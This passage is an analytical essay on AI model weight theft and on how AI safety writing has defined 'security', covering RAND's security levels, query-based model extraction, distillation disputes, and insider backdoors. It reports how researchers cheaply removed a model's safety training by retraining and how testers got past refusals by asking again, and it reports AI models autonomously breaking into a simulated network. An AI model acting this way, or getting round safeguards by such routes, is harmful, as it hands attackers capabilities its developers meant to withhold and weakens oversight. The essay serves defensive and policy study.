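| 100 megabits per second | 7.8 hours | 44 hours |
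| 1 megabit per second | 32 days | 185 days |

Limiting the rate at which a server can send data works against weight theft because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A thousand words of English take up about 6,000 bytes, so even at one megabit per second a server could send about twenty answers of that length a second. A popular service would need a higher limit, but its operator could still notice a machine sending far more data than its answers required.

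A thief can get around the limit. Rounding each weight to half a byte usually lowers a model's quality only slightly, and it shrinks the 350 GB to 87.5 GB, which takes less than 12 minutes to copy at one gigabit per second. An insider might carry the file out on a drive. A limit that makes the copying take 32 days may not stop a government's hackers, since RAND reports that most of the groups it calls advanced persistent threats go unnoticed for years.

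Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that size does not protect a developer's know-how, since a spy could pick up some of it by glancing at a screen. A developer could therefore keep its weights perfectly safe and still suffer badly from lab compromise.

### Why correct answers don't prevent copying

Write f_θ(x) for the answer that a model with weights θ gives to an input x. A perfectly robust model would meet this condition:

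f_θ(x) is correct for every input x that an attacker can choose

In the robustness setting, the attacker chooses the input x, and the model's weights θ stay fixed. A thief copies θ without running the model, so how well the model handles inputs doesn't matter. Even perfect robustness would not make the weights harder to copy, and it would probably make them worth more to the thief.

A thief who has the file can also change θ to new weights θ′, and the guarantee doesn't cover f_θ′. Suppose no retouched pistol could get past the linear filter from earlier, which blocks a listing when its score is positive. A thief who subtracts 1,000 from the constant in the formula has a filter that lets every pistol through.

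That particular change would harm nobody, because the marketplaces would go on using the original filter. But retraining a stolen chatbot could do harm. Its developer may have trained it to refuse requests for help with building weapons, and a thief can train it again to comply. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents, using a retraining service that OpenAI offered and could monitor. A thief with the weights would work in private and could try as often as necessary.

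In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method for making refusals survive retraining, but later that year Qi and others found that modest changes to the retraining procedure could defeat it. If such a method worked, stolen weights would be less dangerous. But resistance to retraining differs from adversarial robustness, because it has to hold for the weights an attacker can reach by retraining, while robustness only has to hold for the inputs an attacker can send. It also wouldn't prevent copying or stop a rival from using the model for harmless commercial purposes.

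Conversely, even if a developer kept its weights perfectly secure, a gun seller could still fool the filter by sending it photographs. Keeping the weights secret makes it harder for the seller to find photographs that work, but it doesn't correct the filter's mistakes.

### The footnote on security and abuse

Amodei and colleagues came close to describing theft in a footnote to their list of related problems, where they distinguished "security" from "abuse". Security concerns "attacks against a legitimate ML system by an adversary", such as a criminal's attempt to fool a face recognition system. Abuse concerns "attacks by an ML system controlled by an adversary", such as a "smart hacker" that a criminal trains to break into a website.

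Weight theft starts as a security problem, because a criminal attacks a legitimate model, at least if the "system" includes the server that holds the file. It becomes an abuse problem once the criminal controls the model and can use it against other people. Neither example includes this transfer of control, because the face recognition system stays with its owner throughout and the smart hacker belongs to the criminal from the start.

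The example of abuse also assumes that the criminal trains the model, so abuse is limited by what criminals can build, but stealing the weights removes this limit. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of words that a language model processes and generates. For $78 million, someone who already had the weights could generate more than 15 trillion tokens.

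The distinction also matters for defence. A developer can respond to an attack on its own system by improving the model or blocking the attacker. Once a criminal is running a private copy, the developer can do neither, and the police and the criminal's targets have to deal with the abuse. It is therefore best prevented before the model is copied, with measures unrelated to how the model answers. For abuse, Amodei and colleagues cited only an open letter about autonomous weapons, which suggests that they saw it mainly as a policy matter. But the footnote only clarified two lines in a list, and they had no particular reason to make the categories complete.

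In a jailbreak, too, a user attacks a legitimate chatbot and then uses it to help attack somebody else. But the developer keeps the weights and can still read the logs, correct the weakness and close the account. Anthropic banned the hackers who had misled Claude Code, which it couldn't have done if they had been running a stolen copy.

### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction is harder to classify, because it threatens the same asset as weight theft but uses the same access path as an adversarial example. For a simple model, a few queries are enough. Suppose a filter uses only two features of a listing, x₁ and x₂, and returns the probability

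p = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), where t = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + β

This is logistic regression. The attacker doesn't know the weights w₁ and w₂ or the constant β, but can compute t = ln(p / (1 − p)) from any answer, so each query gives one linear equation in these three unknowns.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Answer p | t | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | β = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ + β = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.269 | −1 | w₂ + β = −1 |

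The solution is w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and β = 0. The attacker now has the whole model and can calculate its output for (3, 1), which is 0.881, without querying it. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so extracting it takes d + 1 suitable queries, however much data the developer used to train it.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried this on a range of datasets. They recovered each two-class logistic model with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service. They also attacked models they had trained on commercial services under their own accounts. On Amazon's service, they copied a classifier of handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds. On BigML, they used a different method to copy decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of branching questions.

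Neural networks took more work to copy. For a small one with 2,225 unknown numbers, Tramèr and colleagues sent five queries per unknown, and their copy agreed with the original on 99.96 percent of test inputs. When they assumed that the service returned only labels, without probabilities, their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries but could still produce a copy that matched the original on more than 99 percent of possible inputs. A copy would help an attacker fool the original and would let a customer avoid paying for further queries.

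The method does not scale straightforwardly to a large language model. Google's minimum price at the time was 50 cents per thousand queries, so at one equation per query, the queries needed for 175 billion unknowns would cost $87.5 million. The attacker would also have to solve the equations, which are no longer linear.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed how to extract one part of a commercial language model exactly. In its last step, such a model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a large matrix to get a score for every token it might write next. There may be 50,000 scores, but they can vary in only h independent ways because they all come from the same h numbers. An attacker who collects more than h lists of scores can count those ways to find h, a secret detail of the model's design. The attacker can also recover the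 matrix from the same lists, up to a change of coordinates.

Carlini and colleagues extracted this matrix from two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They estimated that extracting it from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. In a model with GPT-3's design, the matrix holds about 0.6 billion of the 175 billion weights, or 0.35 percent. Queries can therefore leak real weights from a commercial model, but a thief who wanted a working copy would still need the weight file.

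An attacker can copy a model's behaviour without stealing its weights by collecting its answers and training another model to imitate them. This is called distillation. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but in 2026 the practice caused disputes between companies. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives in the same month.

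If Anthropic's figures are right, each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges. RAND recommends limiting the number of queries from each set of credentials, but an attacker with 24,000 accounts can stay below quite a strict limit. To detect this, Anthropic would have to recognise that the accounts belonged together.

Calling this theft is a stretch. The companies allegedly broke Anthropic's terms of use, but they received answers that the service exists to provide, and Anthropic's weights stayed where they were. The resulting model has its own weights and may be worse than the original. Whatever it is called, making the model more robust would do nothing to stop it, because somebody who distils a model wants correct answers, which make better training data.

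### Intruders who change the model

An intruder can also alter the training data or the weights without copying anything. The result may be the same as in a poisoning attack, such as a filter that lets through pistols with a yellow sticker, but the intruder achieves it by compromising the lab. Robustness research and ordinary computer security are most useful to each other in this case.

An intruder has more freedom than the attackers in most research on poisoning. In the earlier example, three planted points among a hundred could move a mean by only 0.3 if the developer discarded outliers. An intruder who can edit the training program can remove that check, rewrite the 97 genuine points, or replace the finished result with another number. The guarantees that Steinhardt and colleagues calculated don't apply, because they depend on the clean data staying clean.

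Measures against theft don't necessarily stop someone from altering the weights. A speed limit on outgoing data slows the removal of 350 GB, but the hand-made backdoor in the linear filter changed the weight of a single pixel, which requires sending in only two bytes. A developer needs separate controls on who may change the file. It can also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that will almost certainly differ if anyone alters the file, and regularly check that the file in use still matches it.

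The fingerprint reveals only changes made after the developer recorded it. If the intruder tampered with the data before training, the developer would fingerprint a model that already contained the backdoor. Methods that tolerate some bad data can help, since they work the same way whether the data came from a dishonest supplier or an intruder.

Such tampering is a realistic worry. RAND lists Google among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, and cites a 2010 news report that the hackers had been able to alter source code. But its recommendations concern theft, and it mentions model integrity only as another important subject. Adversarial machine learning researchers usually take the attacker's access as given. Neither group has therefore focused mainly on keeping intruders from changing a model.

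### Weights that anyone may download

Nobody can meaningfully steal a model whose developer has published its weights, and RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of it. RAND recommends that developers decide whether to publish by asking whether a model's risks justify controlling access.

Open-weight models can be abused from the day they are released in the same ways as stolen ones. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* explains that safeguards such as monitoring and limits on users don't reliably carry over to open models, because they depend on controlling access. Refusals aren't much of an obstacle either. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused to reverse-engineer programs, but testers got past this by asking again.

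Open models also affect how much a thief gains. According to The Decoder, they now match the hacking ability that the best closed models had four months earlier. Stealing a closed model would therefore put a criminal a few months ahead of one who waited for an open model, at least in hacking. That is an argument against spending enormous sums on guarding weights. But the UK's AI Security Institute regards those months as time for defenders to prepare with the strongest closed models, and a theft would take that time away.

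Lab compromise is still a risk for a developer that publishes its weights. An intruder could plant a backdoor in the next model before its release, and everyone who downloaded that model would get the backdoor.

### RAND's security levels and where developers stand

No developer can stop every attacker, so RAND set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should be likely to stop. RAND based the levels on its experts' estimates of which attackers could use which routes. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at level 3 (SL3) has also taken the measures for SL1 and SL2.

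| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | Multifactor login, basic control over who can read sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, records of all sensitive access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
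| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware |

SL5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, including an effort designed for one target. It is a large step up from SL4, which covers the kind of operation that leading states can carry out more than a hundred times a year. RAND warns that its levels are neither a complete standard nor a test of compliance.

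RAND's list includes adversarial training at SL2. It is one of two measures concerning model robustness among the about forty that RAND adds at that level. The rest include encryption, guarded data centres, staff training and prompt software updates. This suggests that robustness contributes little to preventing theft.

Developers have said little publicly about which level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI about protecting data centres and weights, the speaker explained RAND's levels and then gave an estimate, warning that this was "not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker also said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, though this was becoming less common. A company that allowed this would fail one of the requirements for SL2.

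RAND was slightly more encouraging in its 2026 report on protecting know-how. The measures at the lower levels follow good industry practice, and RAND thought most leading developers "might already be implementing" them. This was a guess, and it doesn't show whether anyone has reached SL3.

The companies' statements are hard to place on RAND's scale of security levels. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, it reported more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data that exploit the large size of the weights. It aimed to stop criminal groups, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. This is close to SL3, except that RAND also expects an SL3 developer to deal with insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year recommended RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, but outsiders can't tell from these recommendations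 which levels the company had reached.

In 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can attack well-defended systems without human help. It had therefore done more to test its safeguards and security controls. An outsider can't tell from this what level of security the company has reached. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details, which would also help a thief, so the public has only promises and a few examples to judge by.

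### AI models as intruders

RAND's experts judged in 2024 what different attackers could do at the time, and RAND warned that this might change. AI models have since become good at hacking. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so.

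The institute had not planted any route for the models to find. Its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says that the network's design had gone through a security review. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Copying a model the size of GPT-3 at one gigabit per second would have added 47 minutes.

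A leading developer would be a harder target than this network in some respects. As Thesis9 points out, no security team was monitoring it, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public users. But someone who stole the weights could remove those safeguards too, and would then have something very like the "smart hacker" in the 2016 footnote.

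Real break-ins by AI models have mostly required less skill. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. By late September, nobody had observed a rise in cyberattacks to match the record number of software fixes companies were issuing. Reusing exposed passwords is among the oldest routes on RAND's list, and a developer can close it without changing its model.

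## Where weight theft was discussed, and under what name

Writers on the long-term risks of AI discussed theft before any of the agendas appeared. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that a powerful state might use espionage, theft or bribery to acquire an AI project in another country. The passage is in a chapter on whether one project could get far enough ahead of its rivals to dominate the world. Over the next seven years, theft came up mainly in writing on strategy, policy and careers. Few of these writers used the word "weights". Depending on the genre, they referred to openness, espionage, intellectual property or information security.

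### Openness as a choice

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked what would happen if developers promptly published their source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. With the same algorithms, developers would differ mainly in their data and computing power, so more of them would be close to the front. A leader who paused for safety work could then easily lose the lead. Bostrom imagined a control method that takes six months to design and test once the rest of the system is working. In a close race, a less careful team might overtake one that spent those six months.

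Theft would have the same effect. Suppose a developer is a year ahead of its rival and needs the six-month pause. It can take the pause and still finish six months ahead. But if the rival copies the finished system on the day the pause begins, the lead shrinks to the time the rival needs to get the copy running.

Bostrom did not consider this case in the main text of the article, which treats openness as the developer's choice. He suggested that a project might publish freely at first and stop when the technology became dangerous, which works only if the project can then keep its secrets. He did discuss governments taking over AI projects. Publishing code would leave a government "less proprietary material to be grabbed", but publishing a project's capabilities would help the government see when to step in. A government that nationalises a project wants much the same assets as a thief, but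 it can use the law to get them. The hackers he mentioned attack AI systems that run infrastructure, not the companies that build those systems.

A Future of Life Institute post also treated the matter as a decision about what to publish. It argued for a compromise between secrecy and openness, and for deciding separately about technical information (such as data and source code) and strategic information (such as goals and forecasts).

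In his January slides, Bostrom (2017) listed adversarial examples among technical research agendas, alongside interpretability and ways of keeping an AI system correctable. He mentioned the openness of source code and training data later, under "the AI governance problem". Slides are weak evidence of what anyone believed, but other authors divided the subject in much the same way.

### Stolen models in a report on misuse

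*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a policy report on how people might use AI to harm others, discussed the theft of models. Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin led a group of 26 authors. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written the 2016 agenda on accidents.

The report's first priority for research was to learn from computer security specialists, partly because a successful attack on an AI system can give the attacker "access to the algorithms and/or trained models used by the system". The first of its two examples is the theft of photographs used for face recognition, which are data, not algorithms or models. The second is the "compromise" of an algorithm that analyses satellite images, which could mean either copying it or tampering with it.

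*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* then listed six areas for further work. Five of them would do little specifically to stop someone from copying a model:

- red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses
- formal verification
- confidential reporting of flaws, including adversarial inputs
- forecasting what AI will do for attackers
- standard tools for testing AI systems

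"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) lists secure hardware as the sixth of its cybersecurity research topics. It asks whether chips designed for AI could include features "to prevent copying, restrict access, facilitate activity audits". This was a technical research question about theft, published two years after the agenda on accidents, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but it took up only two sentences.

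Theft also limits what secrecy can achieve. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* discusses publishing less, letting customers use a model through a central service that keeps the technical details private, and sharing sensitive results only with organisations that meet certain standards, including good information security. It says attempts to limit the spread of AI code are unlikely to succeed fully, because well-resourced attackers "can use espionage to obtain such code", but that a combination of measures could reduce the risk from less capable attackers. RAND's security levels later distinguished between attackers by capability in much more detail.

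OpenAI, some of whose staff co-wrote the report, published a short summary that did not mention stolen models. Under the heading "Learn from cybersecurity", the summary recommended red teaming, forecasting and confidential reports of vulnerabilities. It compared the report's scenarios to the company's work on concrete problems in AI safety. One of the scenarios also involved a cleaning robot, which attackers hack so that it carries explosives to an important person. Somebody else has already deployed the robot, so the attackers don't need to copy its model.

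### Two kinds of security in a governance agenda

Later in 2018, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) set out questions for researchers in politics, economics and international relations. Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had also worked on the report on malicious use. His agenda includes a summary of technical safety research, based partly on the literature survey by Everitt and colleagues.

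In that summary, "Reliability and Security" means that a system behaves as intended in many situations, "including under adversarial attack". The footnote cites four papers, all about inputs that fool image classifiers. This is the same narrow sense of "security" that Everitt and colleagues had ended up with, and Dafoe passed it on to readers who mostly worked outside computer science.

Dafoe discussed the problem closest to theft under international politics, in a section called "Control, Closing, and Securitization", where securitising research means treating it as a matter of national security. He thought that if a close race made catastrophe more likely, it would arguably be better for the leaders to stop their capabilities "from diffusing to others". He asked how a developer or a state might close off research or computing power, and what legal tools a government could use, but he didn't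 ask in that section how a closed laboratory would keep out spies.

Elsewhere in the agenda, Dafoe asked whether companies patented their AI innovations or kept them as trade secrets, and mentioned a Western worry that China was using its market power to extract know-how from foreign firms. He also wanted ways to check a rival's compliance with an agreement without exposing its technical secrets. He used the phrase "insecure compute," but for a scenario in which an expansionist actor seizes poorly protected computers to run its own software. Dafoe therefore wrote plenty about valuable secrets and who might want them, but treated them as matters of diplomacy and economics.

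### GPT-2 and the decision to withhold a file

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full model's weights, dataset and training code because it worried that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released a much smaller version and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for reporting a flaw privately so that somebody can fix it before the public learns of it.

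The decision made the weights a matter of public debate. OpenAI assumed that anyone who had the weights could misuse the model, which is also why weight theft matters. Its plan depended on keeping the full model's weights private, at least for a time, but the announcement discussed other researchers reproducing the model, not theft. The full GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights, which take up 6 gigabytes at four bytes each. A file that size would fit on a cheap memory stick and take 48 seconds to send at one gigabit per second.

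For GPT-2, reproduction was a more pressing risk than theft. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, released a model of the same size that they had trained themselves. They estimated that the cloud computing cost about $50,000. OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and published the full weights that November, so a thief would have gained at most nine months. Theft becomes more attractive when training costs tens of millions of dollars and the developer never intends to publish the weights.

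### A job for security professionals

The clearest account of weight theft from these years is in a piece of career advice by Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019). Both worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the research on AI risk, but they wrote in a personal capacity. They defined information security as "preventing unauthorized users, such as hackers, from accessing or altering information". Unlike the definition by Russell and colleagues, theirs clearly covers copying a weights file.

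Zabel and Muehlhauser expected states and others to attack leading AI projects to "steal AI-related intellectual property". A successful theft would make it more likely that a malicious or careless group was the first to deploy a very powerful system. It could also intensify a race, leaving less time for alignment research and robustness checks. As far as they knew, this was a common view among people who had studied alignment and AI strategy for several years. They didn't cite a survey, but they knew the field well, and they thanked staff at OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute for comments.

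In February 2018, Open Philanthropy began looking for a security expert to help its grantees, and sixteen months later it still hadn't found one. Good candidates could earn six or seven figures elsewhere, often managing large teams, and the foundation's needs didn't match any standard job. The foundation was also wary of giving a new employee access to sensitive information and knowledge of its grantees' weaknesses, and it worried that grantees might feel they had to work with the person it hired.

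Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that there was demand for about 3 to 15 security specialists motivated by catastrophic risk, mostly in AI. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years, and could plausibly exceed 75. These numbers are small for a problem they considered so serious, but they counted only this niche, not all security staff at technology companies.

Their post separated putting security into practice, which includes protecting a leading AI project, from research. For research, they suggested that security experts could bring useful habits of thought to alignment, study automated hacking, or develop cryptographic methods for rival projects to show each other how they were using their computers. None of these topics is about preventing weight theft. The division wasn't firm, though, since the foundation had wanted its new expert to assess which security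 measures were feasible and how well they would deter attackers.

The post advised readers to look for a job on a strong security team, at Google or in an intelligence agency, and someone persuaded by it would probably have done so. One reader replied that they had applied for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google because of it. Applying was a sensible response, but it would not have led to a paper at a machine-learning conference.

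Strategists concerned with national competition used blunter language. In its proposed AI strategy, the Atlantic Council (2019), an American think tank, put a section called "Meeting the Theft and Acquisition Challenge" under the heading "Protect" and "Ethics and Safety" under "Govern". Here too, the people responsible for making AI safe had separate instructions from those responsible for keeping it from foreign rivals.

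### Hardware that would keep a model on its chip

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), with Brundage and Avin again among the lead authors, asked chip designers and academics to work on the problem. It is mainly about how outsiders could check what AI developers say about their own work, and it covers institutions and law as well as software and hardware. It is a policy report, but its hardware chapter contains a research proposal in nearly the form of a technical agenda.

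The paper first describes methods for protecting data and explains why these leave a model exposed to theft. In federated learning, many phones or organisations train a model together, each keeping its own data and sending back only changes to the model. Differential privacy adds a controlled amount of random noise, so that the finished model reveals little about any one person in the data. Together these methods can keep photographs or medical records private, but they don't stop anyone from stealing the model. Federated learning may make theft easier, because it normally puts a copy of the model on every participating device.

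Encrypted computation can help prevent theft by letting a company with a model and a customer with private data produce a prediction together without revealing the model or the data to each other, but it requires extra computing and communication. Another option was the secure enclave, a protected area of a processor, which the 2017 Berkeley agenda had also proposed. Researchers have defeated some enclaves, but the authors thought an attacker would need relatively extreme measures.

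*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* cites a small test in which training an image classifier inside an enclave took about 5 percent longer than training it outside, at 12.9 minutes rather than 12.3 for each pass through the data. Accuracy fell from 92.4 to 90.8 percent. The test used an ordinary processor, but the most advanced models ran on specialised chips, for which designers would have to develop new security features at considerable cost. They might also have to pay again for every new generation of chips, and many makers of such chips were small companies.

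The paper described as especially promising a chip that might guarantee that a model "will never leave" it, combined with remote attestation. In remote attestation, a device uses a secret key to sign a statement about what it is running, so that someone far away can check it. An intruder with an administrator's password could then use the computer but couldn't copy the weights off it. This would block many of the theft routes that RAND later listed. It wouldn't prevent model extraction, and an intruder might still misuse the model where it was. Large models also have to be spread over several machines, so a practical version would have to protect weights as they moved between chips.

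The proposal shows that weight theft could be made into a research problem with a definite goal, overhead to measure and assumptions to attack. But it required expertise in chips and cryptography that most machine-learning researchers lacked.

### Taxonomies by security researchers

Specialists in attacks on machine learning mostly studied theft through queries. The 2016 survey by Papernot and colleagues, for example, covered extraction but not break-ins. In 2019, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft, who led the interviews with 28 organisations, published *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* with colleagues there and at Harvard. They listed 11 kinds of deliberate attack, including "model stealing", by which they meant recovering a model through carefully chosen queries. They also listed attacks on the software a model depends on, such as buffer overflows, but as ways to confuse or control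 the system.

The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft, the research organisation MITRE and several partners released in October 2020, covered both model stealing through queries and insecure storage, from which an attacker might take the model file itself. It listed both under exfiltration (getting information out). The matrix followed ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of techniques that hackers have used in real break-ins, in arranging techniques by the stages of an intrusion, from reconnaissance and first access to exfiltration and the final damage. It included stolen passwords and phishing among the ways to gain access.

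This format made the weights file harder to leave out because it followed an intruder from the first e-mail to the last download, a path that includes the server where the weights are stored. A classification based on what attacks do to a model's answers can stop at the model's interface. The format was intended for security analysts, who already had to defend the server holding the weights.

The matrix came with case studies. In one, a misconfigured server at the face recognition company Clearview AI exposed source code and credentials that gave access to its cloud storage. Another described the two students' reproduction of GPT-2, which involved no intrusion. By 2020, the collection included a break-in, a query attack and an independent reproduction, although "model theft" fits the last poorly.

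| Work | Genre | How somebody else might get the model | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Philosophy and strategy | Espionage, theft, bribery | Nobody in particular |
| Bostrom on openness, 2017 | Policy | The developer publishes it or a government takes it over | Developers deciding what to publish |
| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2018 | Policy | Hacking, espionage, copying from hardware | Policymakers, AI researchers and security specialists |
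| Dafoe, 2018 | Governance research | Capabilities "diffuse" | Leading developers and states |
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | Company announcement | Release or reproduction | The developer |
| Zabel and Muehlhauser, 2019 | Careers | Cyberattacks by states and others | Security professionals |
| *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, 2019 | Security | Queries | Engineers, lawyers and policymakers |
| *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, 2020 | Policy, with technical proposals | Theft from a computer or chip | Hardware researchers in industry and academia |
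| Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, 2020 | Security | Queries or an insecure file store | Companies' security analysts |

### From career advice to company duty

After 2021 the subject moved closer to the centre of AI safety, at first through the same careers literature. In 2022, Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on the security team at Anthropic, and Lennart Heim, who worked on AI governance, followed up Zabel and Muehlhauser's post with *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, urging the same readers to give information security more priority. One argument in the discussion was that if nobody can secure the development of very capable AI, "that cuts off a lot of potential alignment strategies". For example, a plan that relies on a careful developer staying ahead fails if a careless one can copy its work. On this view, people working on alignment need to know whether security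 is achievable, even if they don't work on it themselves.

In April 2023, the careers charity 80,000 Hours added information security to its priority paths, explaining the decision in *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023). That July, seven American AI companies promised the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased model weights. Model weights were now named in public policy, and the companies were responsible for protecting them.

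Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most alarmed version of the case in 2024. In "Lock Down the Labs", part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that American developers would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He meant algorithms as well as weights, and claimed that a spy could pick up such secrets at a San Francisco party or by looking through office windows. He cared about security partly because a healthy American lead would leave time to make AI safe, which is close to Bostrom's earlier argument about the option to pause. The period he named ended in mid-2026, but outsiders can't easily check the prediction because successful spying often stays secret.

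*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) used "security" for almost everything around a model, including data centres, energy, hardware and software supply chains, staff, signals that leak from equipment, espionage and counterintelligence. It discussed control of the AI itself under a separate heading. The paper gave far more attention to physical facilities than the 2016 accident agenda, which covered misbehaving models at length but included almost nothing about the buildings that housed them.

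### What "security" covers now

Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* in April 2025. The paper focuses on misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm, and misalignment, in which the model knowingly does something its developer wouldn't want. To prevent misuse, it proposes keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them by restricting and monitoring access and protecting the weights from theft.

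Nine years after the list of accident problems, a technical safety agenda from a leading developer included weight theft and treated it partly as a research problem. Much of the protection is ordinary good practice, but a developer also has to let its own researchers run, study and modify a model while letting very few people copy it. That requires specially designed and hardened interfaces.

Shah and colleagues also used "security" for measures against the model itself. If training fails to align the model, monitoring and access controls should still limit the harm it can do, much as a company limits what an untrustworthy employee can reach. Russell and colleagues had anticipated such measures in 2015, when they wrote about containers and attacks from within. These controls can also protect the weights, since a model that can't read its own weights file can't send it to anyone.

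The UK government gave the word another meaning in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Here "security" refers to national security and crime, and the main concern is what people could do to the public with AI. Stolen weights are relevant because they would let a criminal bypass a company's safeguards, but the announcement did not include protecting weights among the institute's tasks.

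The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses "cybersecurity" to cover both attacks that fool or corrupt models and model theft. For high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, the Act lists poisoning and adversarial examples among the cybersecurity problems that developers must address, and it covers robustness to ordinary faults and errors separately. For the most capable general-purpose models, it requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and its introductory text mentions model theft.

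Technical reference works still differ as well. Vassilev and colleagues' 2025 catalogue for NIST leaves out break-ins. The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines "security" in a way that easily covers weight theft, although it doesn't list it as an example.

| Source | What "security" covers | How protecting weights appears |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' promises to the White House, 2023 | Outside hackers and insiders | A voluntary company duty |
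| EU AI Act, 2024 | Robustness to attack in high-risk systems, and protection of the most capable models and their infrastructure | A legal duty |
| UK government, 2025 | National security and crime | Not among the announced tasks |
| Harris and Harris, 2025 | Data centres, supply chains, staff and espionage | Part of a national project |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Theft, misuse and limits on the model itself | A company duty and partly a research problem |
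| NIST's catalogue, 2025 | Attacks on machine learning, including extraction | Left to ordinary cybersecurity where it involves break-ins |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Resilience to technical interference | Covered by the definition but not named |

Calls for research proposals have changed less than the official definitions. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in 21 areas. These included jailbreaks, backdoors and tests of whether developers can contain a misaligned model, but not the protection of weights. The UK institute's Challenge Fund, announced that March, requested work on safeguards, control, alignment and society's resilience. The two calls contained far more about making models behave under attack than about preventing anyone from copying them. Neither call is a full account of what its funder supports, and Open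 Philanthropy almost certainly knew about weight theft, since two of its staff had described it in 2019.

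## Did the usage keep weight theft out of view?

Bostrom wrote about the theft of AI projects in 2014, but it was 2023 before seven American companies promised to protect their unreleased weights. Vocabulary might explain part of the delay, if people who read that AI safety already covered "security" assumed that somebody was dealing with thieves. As an argument, the claim runs like this:

1. Influential agendas treated attackers only as people who manipulate a model's inputs or training data.
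2. These agendas steered researchers, funders and teachers.
3. A heading that seems to cover security makes readers less likely to notice what it omits.
4. So the usage helped cause the neglect of weight theft.

Preventing weight theft is neglected, though the extent is hard to measure. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Chaver, of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates that about 120 people have done significant work on five problems in securing AI infrastructure, including the theft of a company's weights or algorithms. She estimates that this equals 40 to 60 people working full time. She describes her investigation as relatively shallow and thinks she probably missed work that isn't public, which could include much of what companies do to guard their own servers. Her estimate is evidence that few people work openly on the problem, but not that companies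 leave their weights unguarded.

### What the agendas left out

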